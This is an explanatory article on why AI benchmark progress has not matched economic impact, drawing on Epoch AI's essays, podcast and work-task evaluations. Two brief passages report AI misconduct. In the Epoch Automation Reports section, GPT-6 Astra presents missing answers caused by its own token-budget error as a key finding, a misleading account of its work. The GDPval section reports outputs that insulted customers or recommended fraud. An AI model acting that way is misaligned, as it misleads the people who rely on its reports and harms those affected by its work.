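# Epoch AI on why benchmark progress has not tracked AI's economic impact

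## What gap did Ho and Denain set out to explain, and does it still exist?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Since ChatGPT brought large language models (programs that learn to produce text from vast amounts of it) to the public in late 2022, each generation of models has scored higher on benchmarks than the last. Many tests that seemed very hard when researchers wrote them stayed hard for only a year or two. The economy has changed far more slowly. This mismatch matters for forecasting AI's effects because benchmark scores come out within days of a new model, while data on output and jobs come out months later and mix AI's effects with those of other factors.

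Anson Ho and Jean-Stanislas Denain discussed the mismatch in an essay called "The real reason AI benchmarks haven't reflected economic impacts", published by early June 2025. Both are senior researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, and Denain leads its Insights team. The essay appeared in *Gradient Updates*, Epoch's weekly newsletter of short opinion pieces, which don't necessarily reflect the institute's views. Some figures below come from Epoch's formal reports. Ho co-wrote some of those reports, so they are not a fully independent check on the essay.

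Ho and Denain argued, very roughly, that benchmark designers had mostly picked tasks that were cheap to build and easy to score, without aiming at economic value. But whether there is a gap to explain depends on what counts as economic impact.

### GPQA, and what it means to saturate a test

GPQA comes up often in arguments about the gap. It is a set of graduate-level, multiple-choice science questions that subject experts wrote in late 2023. The questions are "Google-proof", meaning that people can't just look up the answers online and have to combine specialist knowledge with some reasoning. The experts also tried one another's questions to check that a chemistry question, for example, was hard for a physicist. A model's score is the percentage of questions it gets right.

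In Epoch AI's May 2026 podcast episode *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, the research engineer Tom Adamczewski sorted benchmarks by how they are marked. For nearly all traditional benchmarks, an ordinary program checks the answers. For others, a language model judges the work, often using a rubric (a list of requirements the work has to meet). People mark a few benchmarks, which was far too expensive when a benchmark had a thousand items but becomes feasible when it has a hundred, or one. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, gave the International Mathematical Olympiad as an example of human marking done well. Google submitted its system's proofs anonymously, and the contest's judges scored them by the same process they used for the students.

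A benchmark reaches saturation when the top systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Burnham judged that this "only really" happened to GPQA in the winter of 2025, about two years after the experts wrote it. Scores had jumped earlier with OpenAI's o1, an early "reasoning model" that works through a problem at length before answering. o1 saturated some supposedly hard mathematics tests but still left room for improvement on GPQA. By comparison, Ho, who hosted the episode, said that most benchmarks now last only months.

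Burnham thought that even a benchmark that models saturate on the day of its release reduces uncertainty about what they can do. On his narrow reading, though, a high score on GPQA shows that a model can solve self-contained science problems like those in GPQA, where the question supplies everything needed. GPQA doesn't measure how much that ability helps a working scientist.

If told in 2020 that AI would answer questions like these, Adamczewski would have predicted "much, much bigger effects" on the economy and society than had arrived by the time models scored around 50%. Adamczewski conceded that this was partly naivety about benchmarks, but thought many other people had made the same mistake and kept making it with newer tests.

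This states the gap clearly, as a comparison between an outcome and an expectation. There is no established way to convert GPQA points into GDP, and if the expectation was unreasonable, the gap reflects bad forecasting as much as it reflects AI. Burnham made a similar point, that people "expect more from benchmarks than they ever should have", but also argued that AI had already had a large impact, since investors had committed enormous resources to it and consumers were paying for it in growing numbers.

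### Four things that "economic impact" can mean

Burnham and Adamczewski were partly talking about different things. Burnham pointed to investment and revenue, while Adamczewski pointed to usefulness and to the productivity statistics. At least four meanings are in circulation:

- use, or how many people and firms use AI, and how often;
- revenue, or what customers pay the companies that sell it;
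- productivity, or how much the economy (or a firm) produces per hour of work;
- work taken over, or tasks and jobs that AI does and people used to do.

AI use, revenue, productivity and the transfer of work from people to AI can change independently. A law firm's staff might consult a chatbot every day on a paid subscription, then spend the time they saved checking its citations. This adds to use and revenue but not to productivity. A second firm might replace a freelance translator with an AI system that costs the same and does about as well. Work has then moved from a person to a machine, but productivity has barely changed. As of late 2026, little of the gap remains for use and revenue. It is still wide for productivity outside the technology industry, and for work taken over by AI the evidence is suggestive but thin.

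Near-daily use of AI more than doubled, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's October roundup of its own research. Frequent use is the easiest kind of impact to have. A person who asks for a recipe every evening counts the same as an engineer who hands over half a day's programming, and much everyday use replaces another tool rather than labour. For instance, Ho mentioned in early 2026 that a chatbot had essentially replaced Google as a default search engine. That is a real change in habits, but it would be very hard to detect in output statistics.

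The same roundup put annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI. Six leading Chinese AI companies together had about a tenth of that combined sum, with ByteDance the largest at $4 billion. Customers are paying Anthropic and OpenAI at a rate of over $100 billion a year, which is evidence that AI has had some economic impact.

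Revenue is better evidence of value than use is, since people don't usually go on paying for something useless. But revenue measures only what buyers spend, and a company still experimenting with AI pays the same price as one that has already used it to cut costs. Technology companies are also heavy buyers of AI themselves. Stewart reported that OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding was soaring. AI revenue could therefore grow rapidly while AI changes very little in industries such as retail or construction.

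**Productivity.** The gap that Ho and Denain described looks much as it did when measured by productivity. Ho returned to the subject in an Epoch AI newsletter post, *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026). By then models had matched professionals on GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark built from realistic job tasks, "and yet, the actual economic impacts of AI remain muted". Three months later, Adamczewski also wrote that the GDPval results did not seem to match the productivity statistics.

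In October 2026 the asset manager Apollo found that AI had brought no gain in productivity or profit to firms outside the technology industry. Moore (2026), in *Top economist warns AI is giving ‘zero financial payoff’ to many firms*, also reported a warning that "mainstream corporate America is pulling back" on AI spending. If that is right, the revenue boom depends on a narrower group of customers than one would expect from the totals.

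Apollo's finding of no extra output per hour deserves more weight than its finding of no extra profit. Profit is a poor guide to whether a technology works. When every firm in a competitive industry adopts the same cost-saving tool, prices tend to fall until profits are back where they started, and customers get the gain. So even if AI were a great success, we would expect roughly no extra profit in the long run. The lack of extra output per hour is harder to explain away. Still, Apollo is an investment firm, not a statistical agency, and its failure to find gains by late 2026 doesn't rule out gains that are small, recent, or confined to a few departments within large companies.

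Official productivity figures are too coarse to settle this. Statistical agencies calculate productivity by dividing inflation-adjusted output by hours worked. The result changes with the business cycle and the mix of industries, and it doesn't separate AI's effect from other causes. Productivity could stay flat even if the firms that use AI most made real gains, or it could rise for reasons unrelated to AI.

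Delay may also explain some of today's productivity gap. Burnham argued that if progress had stopped at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, a good deal of economic value would already have been "baked in", and firms would have needed years to work out how to use such models. This explanation is plausible but convenient, since it could be applied to any technology that has not yet produced the expected gains, and it includes no date by which they should have appeared.

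Epoch AI's research collection *Economic impact of AI* includes a survey that Epoch ran with the polling company Ipsos and published in August 2026. Of 1,106 employed US adults, one in five said that AI now does work they once handed to a coworker or contractor. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about 2.5 percentage points either way, or more if the pollster weighted the answers heavily, so sampling error does not explain the result.

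Of all the figures here, this one comes closest to what people mean when they worry about automation. But it counts people rather than hours, so a manager who has stopped asking an assistant to tidy up one spreadsheet a month would give the same answer as a manager who has let three contractors go. The survey also covered only people in work, so it included those who delegate but would have missed a contractor who lost every client and found no other work. The assistant who no longer gets the spreadsheet has presumably moved on to other tasks. Ho expected the same for Epoch's own staff, predicting that when AI learned to do one task, the bottleneck would move to another, and the job would survive in altered form for longer than a list of its tasks would suggest. In a November 2026 trial listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none of six models met the institute's standard for an employee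 on its real tasks.

### What the national accounts leave out

Perhaps the gains exist but official statistics miss them. Anton Korinek, who heads a research programme at the Anthropic Institute, and Patrick McKelvey, a data scientist at the Bank of Canada, have argued for a version of this. Korinek's role connects him to one of the companies in question. According to Fortune's *AI may already be adding hundreds of billions to the economy* (2026), the two estimate that AI generated about $250 billion of economic activity in 2025, comparable to the whole US airline industry. Official statisticians spread this activity across dozens of categories, such as software, cloud services and data processing, and have no good method for recording how quickly AI improves.

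A quarter of a trillion dollars is still less than 1% of the US economy. The two economists' estimate of the growth rate is more startling, at roughly 2,600% a year in "quality-adjusted real terms" (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 459*).

A number like that comes from quality adjustment, which counts a dollar of spending as twice the output if it buys twice as much AI as it did last year. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023. After four quarters, the price is 0.53⁴ ≈ 0.08 of what it was, a roughly thirteenfold drop. Suppose, for illustration, that spending on AI doubles over the same year. Quality-adjusted output then rises 2 × 13 = 26 times, which is growth of 2,500%.

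Epoch measured "a given level of performance" with five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. An economist who adjusts AI output with a price series of that kind therefore counts benchmark progress as output. The result may describe well what the AI industry makes. But for Ho and Denain's question, it can't be evidence that better benchmark scores lead to more output elsewhere, because it assumes something very similar at the start.

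The other measurement problem concerns chips. Epoch AI estimates that official figures have understated US GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they omit most of the income that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, generates in the US. The shortfall could reach 2 points by 2028. Epoch AI traces the missing value to "fabless" chipmakers, especially Nvidia, which design chips and pay other companies to make them.

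A simplified example with invented numbers shows how income can disappear in this way. A US data centre buys a chip for $100. A factory abroad made it for $20, and Nvidia earns the other $80 for design work done in the US, so US GDP should rise by $80. To calculate GDP, statisticians count the purchase as $100 of investment and then subtract imports. If the chip enters the country with an import value of $100, the two entries cancel, and the $80 is missing from GDP unless statisticians record the design work separately as an export.

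Correcting the error would also raise measured productivity. Growth in output per hour is approximately growth in output minus growth in hours, so an extra 0.3 points of output growth with no extra hours adds 0.3 points to productivity growth, which is not trivial for an economy that usually grows by 2 or 3% a year. But all of that improvement belongs to the companies that design the chips. If a retailer rents computing power from a data centre full of these chips, and its staff sell the same goods in the same number of hours as before, its productivity hasn't changed. For the retailer, Nvidia's newly counted income is part of the cost of computing.

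The same goes for the building boom. Epoch AI puts investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking at 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, double its earlier share of 0.7%. This spending is counted when a company builds a data centre, whether or not anyone later puts it to good use. It supports Burnham's point that investors took the benchmark results seriously. Evidence that they were right to do so would have to come from customers, for example from a comparison of output per hour at similar firms that did and did not adopt AI.

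## Why did benchmarks measure something other than economic value?

Part of the reason is that the people who built the early tests didn't expect language models to do paid work. In *The real reason AI benchmarks haven't reflected economic impacts*, Ho and Denain write that in 2016, researchers working on autoregressive language models, which write by repeatedly predicting the next word, tended not to think of their systems as performing "economically useful tasks" because the systems weren't good enough. Paying an accountant to write a realistic audit task made little sense when a model couldn't stay coherent for more than a paragraph. So researchers may have deliberately settled for proxies, meaning cheap, simple tasks that stand in for the real work.

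Winograd schemas are an example of a proxy. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", the reader must work out what "it" refers to, and the answer changes if "big" becomes "small". Resolving pronouns isn't a job, but the puzzle seemed to need both fluent language and some knowledge of the world. On Epoch AI's podcast, Burnham recalled that a high enough Winograd score had once appeared on a list of signs that human-level general AI had arrived. Models then solved the puzzles, but this did not immediately transform the world. Burnham still thought that a big obstacle to useful AI had gone. Adamczewski doubted that AI would have had much impact if it had stopped improving at that point.

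Ho and Denain called low expectations "another part of the story". A summary on the forum LessWrong presented them as more or less the whole explanation, saying that AI improved so fast that designers didn't realise their tests would soon be obsolete. That explains why tests become obsolete quickly, but not why a model that passes them can't do the job. If a test consisted of a bookkeeper's actual work and models mastered it in three months, it would be obsolete too, but bookkeepers' work would have been noticeably affected.

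Expectations have also changed since 2016. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) lists economic impact among the questions the institute now builds benchmarks to investigate. But the gap didn't close once designers started aiming at real work, as it should have if low expectations were the main cause. Most of the explanation must therefore come from what benchmarks are for and how people score them.

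### Tests for ranking models

A task is useless for comparing AI systems if they all pass it or all fail it. Suppose a designer tries three tasks on ten models. All ten can write a polite reply to a customer, none can run a restaurant for a month, and five can solve a certain geometry problem. The geometry problem separates 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of models, and the other two tasks separate none, so the designer keeps the geometry problem without considering what any of the tasks are worth.

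Something like this shows up in real data. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, tested ten models on 40 work activities from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and what people do in them. Giving technical guidance to colleagues separated the models most. All three activities that involved keeping records, medical records among them, were in the bottom fifth. A designer who wanted a clear ranking would drop medical records, although hospitals pay a lot of people to keep them. (A language model judged the answers, so some of the missing spread may be differences that the judge couldn't see.)

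Ranking was enough for the main users of benchmarks. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) describes the central role of benchmarks in releasing and marketing new AI tools. In the interviews behind *More than Marketing?* (2024), academics generally thought public benchmarks were a suitable measure of research progress, but people making product or policy decisions often found them inadequate and complained that their goals were not well defined or close to real use.

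In *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye of Epoch AI listed three causes of the problem, one of which was that benchmarks are often calibrated to measure progress over past AI rather than to compare AI with human performance. Kwa and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had criticized benchmarks more sharply in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They objected that benchmarks often consist of artificial tasks, and that designers often select tasks that current models fail, which biases any comparison with people.

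Selecting questions that current models fail understates what AI can do at first, then overstates how fast it is improving. Suppose a designer writes 1,000 questions and keeps only the 200 that the best current model gets wrong. That model scores zero on the resulting test, even though it answered 800 of the original questions correctly. Then a rival company releases a model that also misses 200 of the original 1,000, but only half of its mistakes are the same. It gets 100 of the 200 remaining questions right and scores 50%. On a chart, this looks like a leap from 0 to 50% in a few months, though the new model is no better overall. Anyone who expected the economy to change as fast as the scores would be disappointed, even if the questions were about valuable work.

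Burnham thought benchmark designers had become much better about this. He said that around 2019 it "really wasn't clear that benchmarks correlated with anything", and it was too easy to make a test on which models started at zero. He thought the benchmarks that get attention now cover more meaningful kinds of task.

### What a program can grade

Another cause, according to Hong and colleagues, is that benchmarks are often limited to tasks that are easy to grade. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the usual task as text-only, easy to grade, and doable by an expert within several hours. These requirements help researchers retest each new model quickly and without disputes over grading, but each one also excludes some of what people do at work.

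Making a benchmark "text only", for instance, excludes most tasks that involve clicking around on a screen. When Ho tried in February 2026 to get AI to do parts of his job, one task was moving a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter platform Substack and to Epoch's website, which is about two hours of boring work. The better of the two agents copied the main text but made up the footnotes. Ho also cited a METR finding that time horizons (the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with a given probability) were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than METR's headline figures. A text-only test can show that a model is excellent at graduate physics but miss that it is very bad at transferring footnotes.

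The recipe works best in software, so software is a fair place to look at what it leaves out. In an invented example, an online shop charges sales tax twice if the customer changes the delivery address at checkout. A benchmark would give the model the code and an accurate description of the bug. Once the model has finished, a program simulates a checkout with a changed address, checks the total, and runs the shop's other tests to make sure nothing else broke. Marking takes seconds and requires no human judgement.

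Now suppose an engineer meets the same bug at work. On Monday the support team forwards three complaints that "the totals are off". Two turn out to be about currency rounding, which is working as intended, and the third is the tax bug. The fix takes an hour. But the finance team has been refunding the extra tax by hand, so if the engineer releases the fix without telling them, some customers will get their money back twice. Another team is replacing the whole checkout next month and doesn't want anyone to change it. By Thursday the product manager has decided the rounding should change after all. The best response might be to make a phone call and write no code, which the benchmark would count as a failure.

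O\*NET lists 17 tasks for software developers. Fixing errors is part of one, and analysing what users need is part of another. As a made-up example, suppose well-specified bugs take up 6 hours of an engineer's 40-hour week and AI fixes them instantly. The engineer can then do the same work in 34 hours, so output per hour rises by at most about 18% (40/34 ≈ 1.18), or about 11% if checking the AI's fixes takes 2 hours. Meanwhile, AI's score on a benchmark of such bugs could rise from 0 to 100%.

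Burnham credited a similar comparison to Florian Brand, with whom he had reviewed three benchmarks of economically valuable work. Brand likened GDPval's self-contained tasks to fixing a bug or adding a small feature. AI that can do those has changed how software engineers spend their day but has not automated the profession. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, therefore expected progress on such tests to come with real usefulness, but did not think high scores would imply that AI could do digital jobs from end to end.

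Making tasks longer doesn't necessarily fix this, because a task can be very long and still tidy. In MirrorCode, a benchmark that Adamczewski developed, an AI has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. It gets the documentation and a working copy of the program, and can compare its own output with the original's as often as needed. By May 2026 AI could rebuild a text-formatting program whose original code was about 16,000 lines long. Adamczewski guessed, very speculatively, that this would take an experienced engineer several weeks. But the AI always had a clear target and a way to check its progress, which the engineer with the tax bug lacked on Monday.

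### Training to the test

The third cause in Hong and colleagues' summary is that AIs are "sometimes trained to the benchmark", much as students are drilled for the SAT. The crudest form is training a model on the test questions themselves, which Burnham called "abject cheating". A subtler form is training it on thousands of tasks that resemble the test. AI companies do this partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the approaches that scored well more likely.

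Reinforcement learning at this scale needs grading that is quick, cheap and reliable, and so do benchmarks. The tasks that researchers can test are therefore also the ones that companies can most easily train models to do. Ho suggested that AI might be slow to write good newsletter articles because it's hard to say what makes an article good, so companies find it hard to measure improvement and therefore to produce it. If this is right, benchmarks would overstate AI's general progress even if no company ever looked at them, because they sample from the tasks where progress is fastest.

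A model that has practised on ten thousand bugs really is good at fixing bugs, but its score can mislead when someone takes it as evidence about a different kind of work. Averaging over many tests helps only a little. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, which puts scores from different benchmarks on a common scale, acknowledges that models can be optimised for specific benchmarks and that the combined scale inherits most of the weaknesses of its parts. An average can dilute the effect of one company training for one test, but it can't remove a bias that all the tests share.

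### Covering more jobs is different from resembling them

Another complaint is that benchmark tasks come from too few jobs. According to Wang and colleagues (2026), whom Wan and colleagues cite, topics like maths and coding take up 39.7% of benchmarking effort, while the related occupations account for 3.5% of US jobs. Headcount exaggerates this mismatch because it ignores pay. Ho put US software engineering at about 1.7 million jobs with median pay of $133,000, and writing at about 350,000 jobs with median pay of around $70,000. Multiplying jobs by pay gives roughly $226 billion a year for software engineering and $25 billion for writing, so a company that cared only about money would also test its models on a lot of code.

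Estimates of how much work benchmarks cover vary enormously depending on what one counts. In October 2026, Mercor, a company that recruits experts to produce training data for AI, published a map that counted an occupation as covered if at least one of its tasks had five or more test items. Even by this generous standard, benchmarks covered only 208 of 923 US occupations, or 23%. GDPval alone has tasks from 44 occupations, under 5% of the total. Yet an academic study described in *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work* found that GDPval covered 47.8% of work activities, more than any other benchmark it examined. The figures are compatible because occupations share activities. For example, a lawyer and a hospital manager both write reports, so a test that includes a lawyer's report also counts as covering part of the manager's job. All the benchmarks in that study together covered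 only 56.5% of activities, so the others added less than 9 percentage points to GDPval's coverage.

None of these percentages measures realism. A benchmark with one tidy, fully specified question for every occupation in the country would have perfect coverage. Wan and colleagues came fairly close to building such a benchmark. They started from about 4.5 million real conversations with chatbots but found enough usable queries for only 143 of O\*NET's 2,087 detailed work activities. They covered the rest by having a language model play a worker being interviewed about where AI could save time, then turning the answers into test questions. They estimate that their questions cost less than $1,000 to produce, compared with more than $500,000 for GDPval's.

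As a quality check, Wan and colleagues required each generated question to contain all the information needed to answer it. This is a sensible rule for a test, but it excludes tasks that require finding missing information, such as what the finance team has been doing. They acknowledge that GDPval's tasks are of better quality and closer to what workers deliver. Their questions did predict GDPval scores for individual occupations better than general capability benchmarks did, so coverage is useful. But GDPval's tasks are also self-contained, and predicting its scores is very different from predicting output per hour.

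If coverage were the main problem, benchmarks should be a good guide to software and AI research, where there are plenty of tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, checked this against data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the time horizons implied by benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's own work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The benchmark estimate is shaky because it converts Epoch AI's combined capability score into a METR time horizon. But even if the conversion is too high by a factor of ten, benchmarks still overstate the horizon three- or fourfold in the field they cover best, which is hard to blame on missing occupations.

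### Sutskever's rival explanation

The problem may lie more with the models than with the tests. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later Safe Superintelligence, argued this in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He was puzzled by the same gap between benchmark progress and economic impact, and described asking a model to fix a bug. The model introduced a second bug, and when told about that one, it brought back the first.

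Sutskever's explanation begins with training to the test. Companies have to choose what to use for reinforcement learning, and people who want good results on release day take inspiration from the evaluations. This would do little harm if models generalised well to unfamiliar situations, but he thinks they generalise much worse than people do. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best in the world, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. He thinks today's models are an even more extreme case of the first student.

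The analogy helps explain why so many people misread benchmarks. A person who could answer GPQA questions across several sciences would probably be useful in a laboratory, because in people that skill tends to come with others. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) offers some evidence that such skills are less closely linked in AI. It applied factor analysis, which finds groups of tests whose scores rise and fall together, to benchmark results from 421 model configurations. After adjusting for date, it found three groups: work-like tasks that involve several steps, academic knowledge, and physics with other hard reasoning. All four economic benchmarks belonged mainly to the work-like group. So a model's strength in academic questions is an imperfect guide to its strength in work-like tasks. This doesn't show whether the problem lies in the tests or the models, and the paper's structural and predictive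 checks disagree about economic benchmarks.

An experiment with people as well as models would be more informative. Engineers and a model would get the same set of bugs in two versions, one tidy and one with the vague complaints and the uninformed finance team left in. If the engineers fixed 90% of the tidy bugs and 80% of the messy ones, while the model fixed 90% and 30%, the tidy test would be a good guide to how people handle messy work, and the model would be missing something the engineers have. If the engineers also fell to 30% until they could phone the finance team, the messy version would lack information that anybody would need. The next step would be to give the model the same access and see whether its score recovered.

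Burnham also suggested keeping two very different benchmarks hidden, one of dull temporary office work and one of video games, and checking whether models improve on both at once. If they did, that would point to real generalisation. He acknowledged that a company might happen to buy training tasks that closely resemble one of the hidden tests. Adamczewski worried that generalisation isn't a single thing, so success in a new video game might be poor evidence of how well an AI would do on its first day as an office temp.

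The two explanations overlap, since a proxy that works for people but not for models is a bad proxy for models. They differ on what should happen when someone builds a better test. If poor design is the problem, scores on a realistic benchmark should start low and rise roughly in step with AI's usefulness. If Sutskever is right, companies will train towards the realistic benchmark too, and its scores will rise faster than usefulness, as the old ones did. GDPval's short history seems to support Sutskever, because models matched professionals on it within months and productivity barely moved. But its tasks were still self-contained, so someone who blames test design could reply that nobody had yet built the better test.

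## Have more realistic tests closed the gap?

Ho and Denain suspected in *The real reason AI benchmarks haven't reflected economic impacts* that early benchmarks misled people because they were cheap, simple proxies. If they were right, the obvious remedy is to pay for tasks that are closer to real work. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* suggests a milder change, keeping most of the old format and relaxing one part of it. A test could go beyond text, allow answers that are hard to grade, set longer tasks, or pose problems on which human experts no longer beat AI. Such tests take more time and money to build.

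A test can have a looser format and still not resemble a job. In SpireClimb, an Epoch AI benchmark that Stewart described in October 2026, models play the strategy game Slay the Spire by clicking on a screen, for long stretches and without help. In six months the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of runs at base difficulty. That is real progress in using a computer, but the game has fixed rules and a clear way to win, and nobody has to judge whether the result is good enough for a client.

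Several organisations have tested AI more directly, on the kind of work people do for pay. This has closed part of the gap, because the most realistic tests give low scores, which fit flat productivity figures much better than GPQA scores did. But some of those scores are rising fast, and none of the tests measures output per hour.

### GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents

Brand and Burnham compared three such tests in February 2026: GDPval, the Remote Labor Index (from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI) and Mercor's APEX-Agents.

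| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 | 240 | 480 |
| Source | Experts in 44 occupations wrote them | Real projects that freelancers had completed on Upwork | Investment bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers wrote them |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours | 2 hours |
| Information supplied | Only what the task needs | Only what the task needs | Much more than the task needs |
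| Grading | Experts compare the output with a professional's | Experts compare the output with a professional's | A language model checks it against a rubric |
| Top score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% | 30% |

In one GDPval task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to look up the relevant health standards online, then prepare a quote from a supplied price list. One of the freelance projects is to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five short animations of their features, which took the freelancer 60 hours. One APEX-Agents task is to determine whether the data exposed in a breach counts as personal under EU privacy law, and the folder also holds files about an unrelated client.

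The three scores are not all on the same scale. The first two are win-or-tie rates, the share of tasks on which judges rate the AI's output as good as or better than a professional's. (Of GDPval's 74%, 60 points were wins and 14 were ties.) APEX-Agents checks the output against a list of required facts instead of a professional's work. Mercor's reviewers also used language models to make the APEX-Agents tasks harder, so the low score is partly a result of how they chose the tasks. Brand and Burnham couldn't tell how much this had made the tasks less like ordinary work.

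GDPval's win-or-tie rate also counts every loss equally, whether the AI's work was slightly worse or disastrous. According to notes from the podcast Justified Posteriors, 2.7% of the AI's losses on GDPval involved a "catastrophic error", such as insulting a customer or recommending fraud. If that share held for a model that lost 26% of the time, the model would make such an error on about 0.7% of tasks (0.26 × 0.027). A firm that sent out a thousand pieces of work a week would have about seven of these errors to catch.

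In all three tests, the AI gets one set of instructions, works alone without any conversation, and hands in one set of files. A real client would look at a first draft and ask for changes. Office workers are also rarely given exactly the right files, though freelancers, who often know little about a client's business, more often are. APEX-Agents makes the workspace messier by adding duplicate files and half-finished projects, but all three tests leave out the company's policies, strategy and habits, which an employee would have to keep in mind.

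This is why Brand and Burnham didn't take even saturated scores as a sign of full automation. They expected people to spend less of their day producing work and more of it planning, delegating and checking. To measure anything beyond that shift, a test would need complete pieces of work in the messy conditions of a real organisation.

### Rising scores on freelance work

By September 2026, Mercor's page showed a top score of 75.5% on APEX-Agents, about two and a half times February's 30%. The two scores are comparable only if Mercor did not change the tasks or the grading.

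The Remote Labor Index also rose quickly. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 15.8% in July 2026, against 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The best system at the benchmark's launch in October 2025 had managed 2.5%. In whole projects, that is a rise from 6 out of 240 to 38. (The newsletter Import AI (2026) gave Fable 5's score as 16.1%, but 38 out of 240 comes to 15.8%.)

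The test set-up changed as well as the models. The first evaluations gave the AI one hour per project and a computer with little relevant software installed. By July the limit was 24 hours and the computer had over 30 professional programs. A second AI also criticised each draft until it approved one or the budget ran out. Brand and Burnham had suspected that the early results understated what models could do, so some of the sixfold rise probably reflects ability that models already had. But some of the earlier low scores already came from an improved set-up, so set-up changes can't explain the whole rise.

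The Center for AI Safety found that AI's success on the freelance projects did not fall as the time they took humans rose, and if anything went up slightly. Models still can't transcribe a piece of music, which a professional can do quickly, but they can produce in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. Brand and Burnham attribute the low scores partly to models' general weakness at anything other than text.

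Each Fable 5 run could cost up to $150, while the original clients had paid $600 on average. If every run had used its full budget, the 240 attempts would have cost $36,000, or about $950 for each of the 38 good results. The true figure is lower, because most runs were meant to finish within the limit, but somebody would also have to review all 240 deliverables to find the 38. At that success rate, a client who can't tell in advance which projects will work has little reason to switch. That would change quickly if prices fell or success rates doubled again.

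To settle the dispute with Sutskever, one would also need to know whether AI's usefulness to clients is rising as fast as the score. That evidence would have to come from the freelance market, such as what clients pay for 3D models in 2027.

### Epoch AI tests its own work

After Ho's attempt to automate his own job, Epoch AI built a larger test, the Epoch Automation Reports, from its staff's regular work. It has 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Six models each got roughly the context a new hire would get, along with a workspace and a Google account. They had one attempt at each task and no human help.

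The test has some of the messiness of real work that the other three lack, because the models had to find context and use the institute's tools. It is harder than a job in one respect, because the models couldn't ask someone to explain a brief they didn't understand, as a new hire would.

Hong and colleagues graded the work against rubrics describing what Epoch expects from an employee. A score of 100% means Epoch could safely hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead in October 2026 with an average of 65%. Epoch would have rejected every output or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it.

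The failures varied. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their token budget (the amount of text each was allowed to produce) so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. A junior researcher might well make the same mistake. But Astra then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do, which would have misled anyone who read only the write-up.

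Fable 5.1's failure in graphic design was much easier to see. Although it had many examples of Epoch's style, it produced a graph cluttered with too much information, while Epoch's own designer made a clean, simple one. More generally, the leading models did well on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, but worse when they had to use judgement or pick up a pattern from examples. Models with downloadable weights struggled even with the clearly defined tasks.

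Hong and colleagues removed one task, making a basic chart, from the test because Fable 5.1 can usually produce an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work. The finding that "no output was good enough" therefore makes AI look slightly less capable than it is. If testers remove each task once AI masters it, AI will always fail the remaining tasks, however much of the job it has taken over, so a forecaster would learn more by counting the removed tasks.

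Newer models also fell short in Epoch's November trial, which Hong (2026) described in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work*. The six that failed included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, even though these two have the highest scores on Epoch's combined capability index. A pass-or-fail result can't distinguish a model that has barely improved since October from one that now narrowly misses.

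### Why 65% can mean almost no finished work

Hong and colleagues warned against reading a score of 65% as two-thirds of the way to automation, partly because models may be meeting the easy rubric items first. Models can suggest promising research directions, for example, but have more trouble designing an experiment that someone could run.

The reason is also partly arithmetical. Suppose a client will accept a piece of work only if it meets all ten requirements, and the AI's chance of meeting each one is independent of the others. If that chance is 65%, about 1% of outputs are acceptable (0.65¹⁰ ≈ 0.013). At 80% the share is about 11%, and at 95% it is about 60%. So a benchmark that reports the average share of requirements met could climb from 65% to 80% while most outputs remained unusable, and the next 15 points would make most of them usable.

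Real requirements aren't independent, because a model that misunderstands the brief will probably miss several at once. In the extreme case, a model could reach Epoch's average score of 65% by doing 65% of tasks perfectly and getting nothing right on the rest, and 65% of its outputs would then be acceptable. Epoch's results rule out that extreme, since no output passed, but 11 tasks are too few to narrow down the true acceptance rate very far. A model that could do 24% of such tasks acceptably would still fail all 11 about one time in twenty. Epoch's 0% acceptance rate is therefore quite compatible with the 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index.

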